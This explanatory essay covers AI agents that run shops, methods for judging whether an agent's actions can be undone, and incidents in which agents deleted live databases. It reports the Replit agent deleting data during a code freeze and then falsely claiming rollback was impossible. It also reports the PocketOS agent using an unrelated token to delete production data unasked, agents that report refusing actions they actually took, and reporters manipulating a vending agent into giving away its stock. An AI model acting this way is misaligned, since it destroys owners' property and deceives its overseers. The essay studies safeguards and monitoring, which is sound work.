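Anthropic's Project Vend was an early test with real money. For about a month in spring 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The agent chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers. It sold some goods below cost and gave discounts to people who asked for them, and the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

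Under its instructions, the agent would be bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. As a stopping rule, this would let an agent lose the owner's whole investment before it had to stop. Anthropic continued the project with newer models despite the loss. This was reasonable because the company wanted to learn how agents behave, and the shop produced information even when it lost money.

A later vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated its agent into giving away all the stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The bankruptcy is weak evidence about whether people wanted to buy what the machine sold. The owner of such a machine should stop customers from changing the prices before judging whether the business can make a profit. A customer or competitor who can talk an agent into giving away its stock might also be able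 to talk it into closing the business.

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The shop opened in April 2026, according to Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026). Its manager, an agent called Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Komando.com's *World's first AI store manager* (2026) says Luna received $100,000 and used it to sign a lease, negotiate with suppliers and hire staff. Luna could therefore make commitments that an agent cannot undo alone.

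The shop was still open in September 2026, but it seemed to be doing badly. Slashdot's headline about a visit by the news site SFGate described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. One visit is weak evidence of how much business the shop usually did, and it doesn't show how much of the $100,000 was left.

The shop might be worth keeping open even at a large loss. Barmann sees no clear purpose for it except as marketing for Andon Labs. If that is right, the owner's return includes publicity that never appears in the shop's accounts. Suppose that each month the shop loses $10,000 but brings the company publicity that would otherwise cost $15,000. The company should keep it open, but an agent that looked only at the accounts would wrongly recommend closing it. An agent therefore can't judge a closure until the owner has told it everything the business is for.

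There are no known reports of Luna proposing to close the shop. It is unclear who would decide, though presumably it would be Andon Labs, which set up the experiment.

### A dismissal with human sign-off

According to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and had received repeated warnings from Luna. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Several news sites reported in August 2026 that an AI manager had fired a human for the first time, although people had kept the power to decide.

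Luna was slow to use the power it had. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed to be reminded of it before acting. Pandey likewise connects the case with agents' difficulty in acting without a direct prompt. Luna's lapse resembles that of the agents in MerchantBench that stopped following up on their earlier decisions. A simple program could have counted the late arrivals and alerted both Luna and the owner when the count reached the limit.

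The reminder also makes it harder to say who started the process. If the people who later reviewed the dismissal sent it, they prompted the recommendation they approved. Their review would then be less independent than it looks, and Luna's part in the decision would be smaller than the headlines suggested.

A single approved recommendation cannot show how often the reviewers would catch a mistake. This one was also unusually easy to check, because anyone with the shift records could count the late arrivals. If Luna recommended closing the shop, the reviewers would have to judge a sales forecast, and much of the evidence for it would come from Luna.

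## Can an agent tell what cannot be undone? Methods and tests

An owner who lets an agent pause a shop but not close it needs a way to tell, before the agent acts, whether an action can be undone. Researchers first tried to have agents learn this by trial and error. Most current methods for language-model agents instead rely on people to label actions in advance, so they are only as accurate as those labels.

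### Learning from experience

The early work was in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A robot that knocks a part off its table learns nothing more until someone puts the part back. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a second program to return everything to its starting state. Before each action, the system estimated how well this reset program could recover afterwards. If the estimate was too low, the system blocked the action and let the reset program take over. In a small grid world, a stricter threshold cut the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening the task. But the agent still had to get stuck sometimes in order to learn, so the method does not suit dissolving a company, which can happen only once.

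Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it made other states of the world harder to reach:

$$r-\beta d,\qquad d=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(R(s';s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_t$ is the current state, and $s'$ is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. $R(x;y)$ is the chance of getting from state $x$ to state $y$, $|S|$ is the number of possible states, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

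Suppose a shop has a customer list and an order history, and the agent can delete either file but restore neither. With both files present, the agent can reach all four possible states. If it deletes the customer list, it loses access to the two states that include the list, so $d$ is 2/4, or 0.5. If it deletes both files, it loses access to three states and $d$ is 0.75. With $\beta=10$ and a reward of 20 for deleting the list as the owner asked, deleting only the list scores 15 and deleting both scores 12.5, so the agent deletes the list and keeps the order history.

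An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 whether the agent deletes one file or both, so an agent that has to delete one has no reason to spare the other. In a test where a robot had to push a box out of its way, the robot still pushed the box irreversibly into a corner under this measure. With the newer penalty, it took a slightly longer route and kept the box movable.

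The result also depends on the baseline against which the agent's effects are measured. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. An agent rewarded for saving a failing shop could similarly close it afterwards, because the shop would have closed without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but it treats inaction as harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. A shop that owes rent can also fail if the agent does nothing, though more slowly. The exact calculation also requires the chance of getting from every state to every other, which is feasible to compute only in tiny simulated worlds.

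Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, used the order of events to detect irreversible changes. A door can be open before or after it is closed, but a vase is always whole before it is broken. They trained a classifier to guess which of two observations came first, and treated a change as irreversible if the classifier was confident enough. In a simulated garden where walking on grass spoiled it, an agent that filtered out actions judged irreversible in this way spoiled no grass during training, though it learned more slowly.

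This method can label an action irreversible merely because people rarely reverse it. If owners rarely reopen closed shops, a closure will look final even where reopening takes one click. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the classifier misses slow reversals because it considers only a fixed stretch of time. The paper instead uses a running estimate from the agent's own experience. That still takes many attempts, and no owner will close a shop hundreds of times to provide them.

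### Labels written in advance

Waghmare and Sufi, whose three conditions for exact reversal few wind-down steps meet, sort the actions of language-model agents into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act | Read the accounts |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then tell the owner | Edit a private file after copying it |
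| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or keep to an agreed budget | Buy stock that the supplier will take back for a fee |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Cancel someone's login |
| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without approval | Email customers that the shop is closing |

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 software tools by whether their actions can be undone. They always counted a message meant for outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender could delete it later, and did the same for any action the system didn't recognise. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115 in the irreversible class.

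When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, only 75 ratings matched the original labels, while 67 were more severe and six were milder. One reviewer with an AI assistant can't establish which labels are right, but the result shows how much the ratings depend on assumptions, such as who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi also compared their labels with the hints that tool makers provide, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The labels and hints differed for 118 of 481 tools. For 61 of these, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask. Following the hints led to 41 requests that the labels did not require and missed 20 that they did.

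One label per tool may also be too coarse. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box but Safari did not. All three lost an unsaved draft in a rich-text editor. The right label for closing a tab therefore depends on the browser and the page.

#### What the agent believes and what it has changed

Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent's beliefs (its instructions, notes and observations) from the changes it has made in the world. A program can always restore the beliefs to an earlier point by deleting the later text, but it can undo the changes only as far as the agent's actions allow.

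The reversibility ratio is the share of a task's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. If a shop's agent has 12 tools, and five only read data while three make changes it can exactly undo, the ratio is 8/12, or 67%. An owner can calculate this before the agent starts. But the ratio counts every tool equally, however often the agent uses it and however much harm it can do. Adding four tools that only read reports would raise the ratio to 75% without making a closure any safer.

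Zhai and colleagues tested how agents cope when a user changes their mind. The agents planned events, arranged travel or published reports, and the new request arrived just after the first step that the agent could not exactly undo. Their method finds the earliest step that conflicts with the new request, compensates for it and replans from there. The table shows the averages for the model DeepSeek-V3. Another language model scored quality from 1 to 5.

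| Response to the new request | Quality | Completed steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the request from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.4 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Accept the request but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the request | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict was about as good as starting over and wasted far less work. Its quality score fell from 3.70 when every tool was reversible to 2.92 when only a quarter were. With Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the method scored 2.07, no better than the 2.08 for ignoring the request, so its success seems to depend on how well the agent can replan. The simulated tools also came labeled by class, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent could work out the classes itself.

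### Looking for the way back before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a program look for a recovery sequence before the agent may act. The program consults a hand-written list of which tools undo which, and checks it against the current records. Each recovery step $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores at or near 1, compensation scores less if more is lost, and a step with no way back scores 0. The whole sequence $\pi$ scores as much as its weakest step:

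$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$$

Suppose the agent wants to take down a product page and cancel a supplier's order. Republishing the page scores 1, but reinstating the order scores 0.7 because the supplier charges a fee. The sequence scores 0.7, below the limit of 0.80, so the program blocks both actions. If the program averaged the scores instead, steps that are easy to undo could raise a sequence above the limit even when one step is hard to undo.

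Kang and colleagues tested this with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. At the airline, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. At the retailer, five of the six did worse, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The actions the program blocked most often there were returns and exchanges, which customers may be entitled to. A wind-down would have the same problem, because the owner wants its steps carried out even though most are hard to reverse. A program that blocks them would keep a failing business open.

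It is also unclear whether searching for a recovery sequence helped. On the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues tested a version that listed so few inverses that it refused nearly every change. That version raised the score of the model Qwen3-8B by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080 in a separate set of runs. The gains may therefore come simply from refusing more often. The researchers also did not run the recovery sequences to see whether they worked.

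A proposed sequence of steps for undoing an action could still help the person who has to approve that action. If an agent proposing to end a lease has to write "negotiate a new lease with the landlord", the reviewer can see that undoing this depends on the landlord.

### What agents check for themselves

An agent can also take an irreversible action on the wrong item. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to do things such as cancel a named customer's flight when two reservations matched the name, and varied what the search tool returned. The table shows how often 36 earlier models went ahead without asking.

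| What the search returned | Went ahead |
|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% |
| Both reservations | 20% |

The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always looked up the second reservation when the search results showed a count of two, and then never cancelled either one. But when nothing pointed to a second reservation, they went ahead with the cancellation in 93 to 100% of trials. More careful models can't make up for a tool that omits information they need. If an owner with two storerooms tells an agent to "end the storeroom lease", the search should return both leases.

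An undo option can make agents less careful. Zhao and colleagues told 13 of the earlier models that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record. Models that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 models that went ahead despite a count of two records, 11 told the user about the second record in at most half of those cases. A user who doesn't know about the second record is unlikely to undo the action in time.

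*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes cases in which an agent takes an irreversible action and then says it refused to. A shop owner should therefore take the list of completed steps from the tools' logs rather than from the agent's report.

### Pairing each step with one that offsets it

Database engineers have long dealt with jobs that they cannot simply cancel halfway. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described a solution called a saga, which pairs every step with a compensating transaction that offsets it. If step four fails, the program runs the compensating transactions for steps three, two and one, in that order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

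For example, an agent preparing a clearance sale might cancel the next supplier order, move the stock to a warehouse and advertise the sale. If the sale falls through, the agent withdraws the advertisement, brings the stock back and places the order again. The shop has paid for transport twice, and some people have seen the advertisement, but it can still trade.

Kang and colleagues describe two agent systems that work on this principle. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the job. STRATUS, which repairs cloud computing systems, keeps a list of completed actions that a separate agent can undo.

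Compensation depends on knowing which steps took effect. Suppose an agent refunds a customer and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer may get two refunds, and if it doesn't, they may get none. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with and without such a lost confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but on the tasks they had completed, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Commercial models showed a similar gap.

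Agents that simply tried again caused a duplicate in 53.3% of trials. Keeping a private log barely reduced this, to 51.7%, because the log recorded what the agent had requested but not whether the other company's server had done it. Putting a unique reference number on each request eliminated duplicates wherever the server used the number to recognise repeats, but only three of the 12 tasks had such a server. Before a wind-down, the owner should find out whether the bank and the payment company recognise repeated requests this way. Sah and colleagues also list faults that occur during compensation, but did not test them.

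### Why a snapshot cannot recall a dismissal

A snapshot saves the state of a system so that a program can restore it later. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns an agent's context and computing environment to an earlier point, and keeps notes on the failed attempt to help the agent do better next time. *ChronoMem* (2026) does the same for an agent's long-term memory, but leaves the application's developers to handle other companies' services.

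Restoring a snapshot cannot recall an email or a dismissal, because the effects are outside the system that the snapshot covers. The employee has read the letter and may have accepted another job. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, explains that an agent often cannot literally undo such commitments because it doesn't own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any form of rollback.

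Restoring a snapshot can even add to the damage. If the agent's memory is restored to a point before it sent the letter, the agent may send it again. The record of messages and payments therefore has to be stored where a rollback can't change it.

Restoring a snapshot can also erase changes that other people have made since it was taken. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later change to a separate paragraph, and then restored the original file. This erased the later change in all four versions of the test. A program that compared three versions of the file removed only the agent's edit, but it had to leave the decision to a person when both changes affected the same line. For the shop, restoring Monday's database on Friday would delete the orders placed in between.

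### Ordering a wind-down

The small shop should delete its data last because, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out, an early irreversible step can limit every later correction. For the whole wind-down, the five classes give roughly this order:

| Step | Class of its main effect | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the accounts, lease and contracts | No effect | Nothing |
| 2. Copy the data and test the copy | Restorable | Nothing |
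| 3. Pause sales | Hard to recover | A working copy of the data |
| 4. Cancel supplier orders | Compensable | A decision to close |
| 5. Sell the stock | Compensable | Permission to sell at a loss |
| 6. Give notice to the employee and landlord | Hard to recover | A date by which the stock will be gone |
| 7. Pay debts and dissolve the company | Hard to recover | Sale of everything the company owns |
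| 8. Delete the data | Irreversible | The end of any refunds and disputes |

Pausing sales ranks higher than it seems to deserve because Waghmare and Sufi put every change to a service's availability in the "hard to recover" class. Under their rules, the agent would have to ask before each pause. The scheme lets an owner whose shop can reopen quickly record an exception.

The classes are also too broad to determine the sequence of actions on their own. Cancelling an order, selling stock and giving notice all involve messages to outsiders, so all three are irreversible if the classes are applied strictly. To rank them, the agent has to estimate how much it would cost to remedy each one.

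Some hard-to-reverse steps should not wait until the end, because delay costs money. Let $q$ be the chance that the owner changes their mind during a delay, $K$ the cost of making good the step if they do, and $D$ the cost of the delay. The step should wait if

$$qK>D$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the owner changes their mind in the next month. Replacing the lease would cost £3,000, so the expected loss from giving notice now is £150. Waiting a month would cost £300 in rent, so the agent should give notice now. Rebuilding the customer data would cost £5,000, so the expected loss from deleting it now is £250. Storing it for another month would cost only £10, so the agent should keep it. For a dismissal, $K$ should include the harm to the employee as well as the cost to the owner.

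The agent should also make sure it can finish the closure before it takes the first step it can't offset. A shop that has given up its storeroom but has no buyer for its stock is worse off than one that is either open or closed. So before the agent gives notice on the storeroom, it needs a buyer and enough money for the remaining bills.

### Steps that are safe only one at a time

If the shop's data exists in two places, the agent can delete either copy and restore it from the other, but it cannot undo deleting both. A system that classifies the two deletions in advance will label each one restorable and allow both. A weakest-step score has the same flaw, since two steps that each score 1 also score 1 together, unless the program detects that one deletion removes what the other's recovery needs. Kang and colleagues' program checks some conditions of this kind but does not simulate the full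 state after an action. Classifying each step again just before the agent takes it is safer, because after the first deletion the system can detect that no other copy remains and block the second.

Information can leak in a similar way. Reading a private file is harmless on its own, and so is opening most web pages, but an agent that has read the file can leak it by opening a page. Waghmare and Sufi therefore added a rule that treats any outgoing request as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of 2,158 earlier runs, some of which included attacks on the agent. The rule would have asked for approval before all 29 of the harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a rule that asked before every change but never before reading. In 1,209 harmless runs, it raised the number of approval requests only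 from 1,895 to 1,904. All 11 of the additional harmful actions were caught because the rule treated visits to web pages as possible leaks. Because the test used recordings, it couldn't show how the agents would have reacted to a refusal.

Merely reading something can also prevent a later action. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents on "trap reads", which cannot be undone within the task and block a change the agent needs to make later. An everyday equivalent is opening a link that displays a password only once. An owner should check for such reads before giving an agent free use of every read-only tool.

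### Help that may not come, and periods that run out

Recovery that depends on another person can fail if that person does not cooperate. A supplier may refuse to reinstate a cancelled order, or may charge more because the shop has no alternative. The owner can reduce this risk by agreeing terms in advance. If the supplier promises in writing to reinstate the order within 30 days for a £50 fee, the cancellation becomes compensable at a known price.

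The agent can also lose the ability to reverse a step. If it closes the shop's email account early, it may no longer be able to reset the bank password. It should therefore keep the accounts and logins it would need for recovery until the other steps are complete. *Always-On Agents* found no work that measures how well an agent can reverse its outside effects after its authority has lapsed.

Many actions are reversible only for a time. Grinsztajn and colleagues' definition of reversibility can include a limit on the number of steps an agent has to return to its earlier state. A business needs the same kind of limit, measured in days. An undo period protects the owner only if it is longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake plus the time it takes to correct it. A 30-day backup is too short if the owner reads a report once a month and restoring the data takes three days. Mistaken closures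 need especially long undo periods because a mistaken closure is harder to notice than one that comes too late.

The owner can get the same business back only until the first deadline passes. The hosting company may keep the shop's pages for two years, but if the supplier's promise lasts 30 days and the employee has to answer another job offer within two weeks, the owner has two weeks. The agent should list these deadlines before it starts, and ask the owner to confirm the closure before the earliest one passes.

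## Destructive actions and human approval in deployed systems

An agent that runs a shop could close it by accident as well as on purpose. Agents have already deleted live databases and cloud systems that people relied on. In four well-documented cases, each agent destroyed something while working on another job, and none had concluded that a business should end.

These cases show three kinds of error. An agent may decide to end something that should have been kept, or carry out a sensible decision on the wrong target. Someone may also be wrong about whether a deletion can be undone.

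### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the software. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a press report on a university blog, he had spent nine days using the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to freeze the code, and came back to find it had erased the database. The reason is unclear because much of the public evidence consists of the agent's own replies.

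The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation said a rollback also reverses database changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, which suggests that the agent had been able to change live data while developing the app. Replit also added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

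The agent deleted something it had no reason to delete, then wrongly claimed that the data could not be restored. The false claim can also cause harm, because an owner who believes the data is gone may start rebuilding it by hand or overwrite what is left.

### A cloud system deleted in order to rebuild it

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour interruption to one of its systems in December 2025. The Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to the system. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

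Amazon blames the outage on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. It calls the outage extremely limited, saying it affected only a tool that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says its AI tool Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The company also denies a second incident that its employees described to the newspaper.

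Amazon's account of the December incident explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, while the newspaper's sources explain why it did so, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon has a commercial reason to blame the user, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents about a series of incidents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference disappeared before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

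If the newspaper's account is right, Kiro was wrong to delete the environment. It may have treated the deletion as harmless because it planned to rebuild the environment straight away, but customers had no service in the meantime. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

### Two deletions that hit the wrong target

PocketOS sells booking and payment software to car rental companies. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database and recent backups in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

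The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed to match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a token (a kind of password for programs) and found one in an unrelated file. According to a summary on bubbles.town, someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete live storage. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same volume as the data.

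PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data, but later restored it from disaster backups held elsewhere. It also extended a policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement.

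The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A model can produce a plausible reason for an action afterwards, whether or not that reason was the actual cause. The agent clearly deleted the wrong thing, but it was also wrong to delete anything, since nobody had asked it to.

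The fourth case is a purer example of a wrong target. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a site for data and machine learning courses, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a second website to AWS. The agent had advised against putting both sites on the same infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware, but Grigorev did not think two setups were worth the cost and trouble.

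A setup mistake had created duplicates of some resources, and removing them was sensible. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds or removes cloud systems from a written description. That description also covered the live course site, so the agent's command deleted the site and two and a half years of records too. It also deleted the snapshots Grigorev had been relying on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day.

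Terraform can list its planned changes before it makes them. Grigorev let the agent both produce that list and make the changes, without reading the list himself. He takes much of the blame in his account, which nobody disputes.

In all three database cases, the owner got the data back because the platform or cloud company still held a copy. A shop owner should therefore keep at least one backup that the agent's login cannot delete.

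#### Later cases

Newer models still delete the wrong things. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 deleted a live database in July 2026 after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups recovered only part of the data. In the same month, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

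Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that in September a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a person who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost nearly 5,000 files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the deletion to junctions, which are links that make one folder lead to another. A command that seems to empty one folder can therefore empty a different one.

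### Why incidents do not give rates

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counted 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Nobody has published the total number of deletions agents made, so we can't tell whether such damage is common or rare. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a count of 698 incidents from public transcripts and a fivefold rise in six months. Agents may have become less reliable over that time, but people may also have used them more or posted more about their failures.

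Incident lists also miss most cases in which an agent keeps something running that it should have ended. An agent that pays for a useless server for a year does not make the news the way a deleted database does. The lists therefore cannot show whether agents are too ready or too reluctant to end things.

The cause of a publicised incident can be uncertain, so a list of AI agent incidents may include ordinary human mistakes. In October 2026, the finished edit of a Swedish reality series disappeared weeks before its premiere. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Prada (2026) reported in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup.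 The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the whole season again.

Logs could settle many of these disputes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that the research organisation METR adds to as it finds new cases, includes none in which an agent effectively erased the evidence from its logs. But outsiders can rarely see a company's logs.

### How often agents act irreversibly

Records of ordinary use come closer to showing how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. The calls came from companies that build their own agents on Claude. A Claude model judged each call from its context, and 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

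The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher than the share of actions that are irreversible. If every job took 125 actions and exactly one was irreversible, only 0.8% of actions would be irreversible, even though every job included one. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files many times. An agent that winds down a shop would probably take fewer actions, with a larger share of them hard to reverse.

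The researchers also had to judge each call separately because they could not link the calls into complete jobs, and this method can miss steps that are harmful only in combination. It could not reliably distinguish real actions from tests, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the calls by hand. The sample covers only Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. That figure is probably too high, because the model sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Human involvement was less common in complex work, at 67% of calls versus 87% for the simplest tasks. Closing a business is complex work, so an owner should not assume that someone will be watching the important steps.

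### How people handle approval requests

Users approve nearly everything that Claude Code asks about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that they accepted 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove people are careless. If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The figures also leave out people who no longer see most requests, and about a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

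#### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

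The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, a model that checks each action before the agent carries it out, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply the following split:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Adding this kind of human review to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands by less than one percentage point.

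The testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Frequent requests may have worn down their attention, though the testers who reached 50 may also have been working faster from the start. None of the testers had their own data at stake. A shop's owner has more to lose and might read the requests more carefully.

Code reviews show a similar trend. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code. As people used the agents for longer, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Some of this change could be justified if the reviewers had learned which code they could trust.

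#### What the classifier misses

Anthropic built the classifier and benefits if customers rely on it, so its weaker results deserve as much attention as its stronger ones. In March, the company tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

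In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Likewise, an owner who tells an agent to "sort out the storeroom" has not agreed to end the lease.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The sample includes only flagged sessions from customers who had agreed to share data, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Users also chose between manual approval and the classifier themselves, so the two groups may have given their agents different tasks.

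Cursor reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Only about 7% of chats that use the classifier lead to an interruption, because the agent can often find a safer way to continue. A classifier can therefore greatly reduce the number of approval requests, but these figures do not measure how many harmful actions it lets through.

#### From approving to interrupting

People change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

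Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction. Either way, interruption works for mistakes that develop slowly enough for a person to notice, such as a series of bad price cuts. It would not have saved the PocketOS database, which was deleted in nine seconds. An owner who prefers to watch and interrupt still needs a separate safeguard for actions that finish before anyone can react.

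### Fewer requests that show what will be lost

In the earlier example of an agent that proposes to close a business, a reviewer had to catch at least 16% of mistakes to be worth having. The testers caught a smaller share than that on average, and a far smaller share after 50 requests. A reviewer might do much better with closure proposals, which are rarer and easier to understand than lines of code, but an owner who relies on sign-off should not assume so.

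Asking for approval less often should help. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible and it asks only about those, it would make eight requests per 1,000 actions instead of 1,000. But even early in a session, the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six, so the requests also have to improve.

People look more critically at plans than at single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of individual requests. This is only weak evidence that plans help people spot danger, because a user may reject a plan just to get a different design. Still, unlike a bare command, a plan gives the reviewer the purpose of the action and the steps that follow it.

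A request should also show what the action would destroy. In the PocketOS case, Crane would have learned very little from a request to delete a storage volume identified only by a long code. A better request would have shown that the volume held the live bookings database, that its recent backups would be deleted too, and that the newest separate copy was three months old. No published experiment covered here compares the two kinds of request, but Anthropic's researchers could do so in their test by giving half of the testers a list of losses with the dangerous command.

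The list should come from the cloud provider or the shop's accounts, because the agent may get it wrong. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and the PocketOS agent guessed. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its classifier reads, partly so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. A human reviewer needs some explanation, but should be able to see the facts separately from the agent's case for closing.

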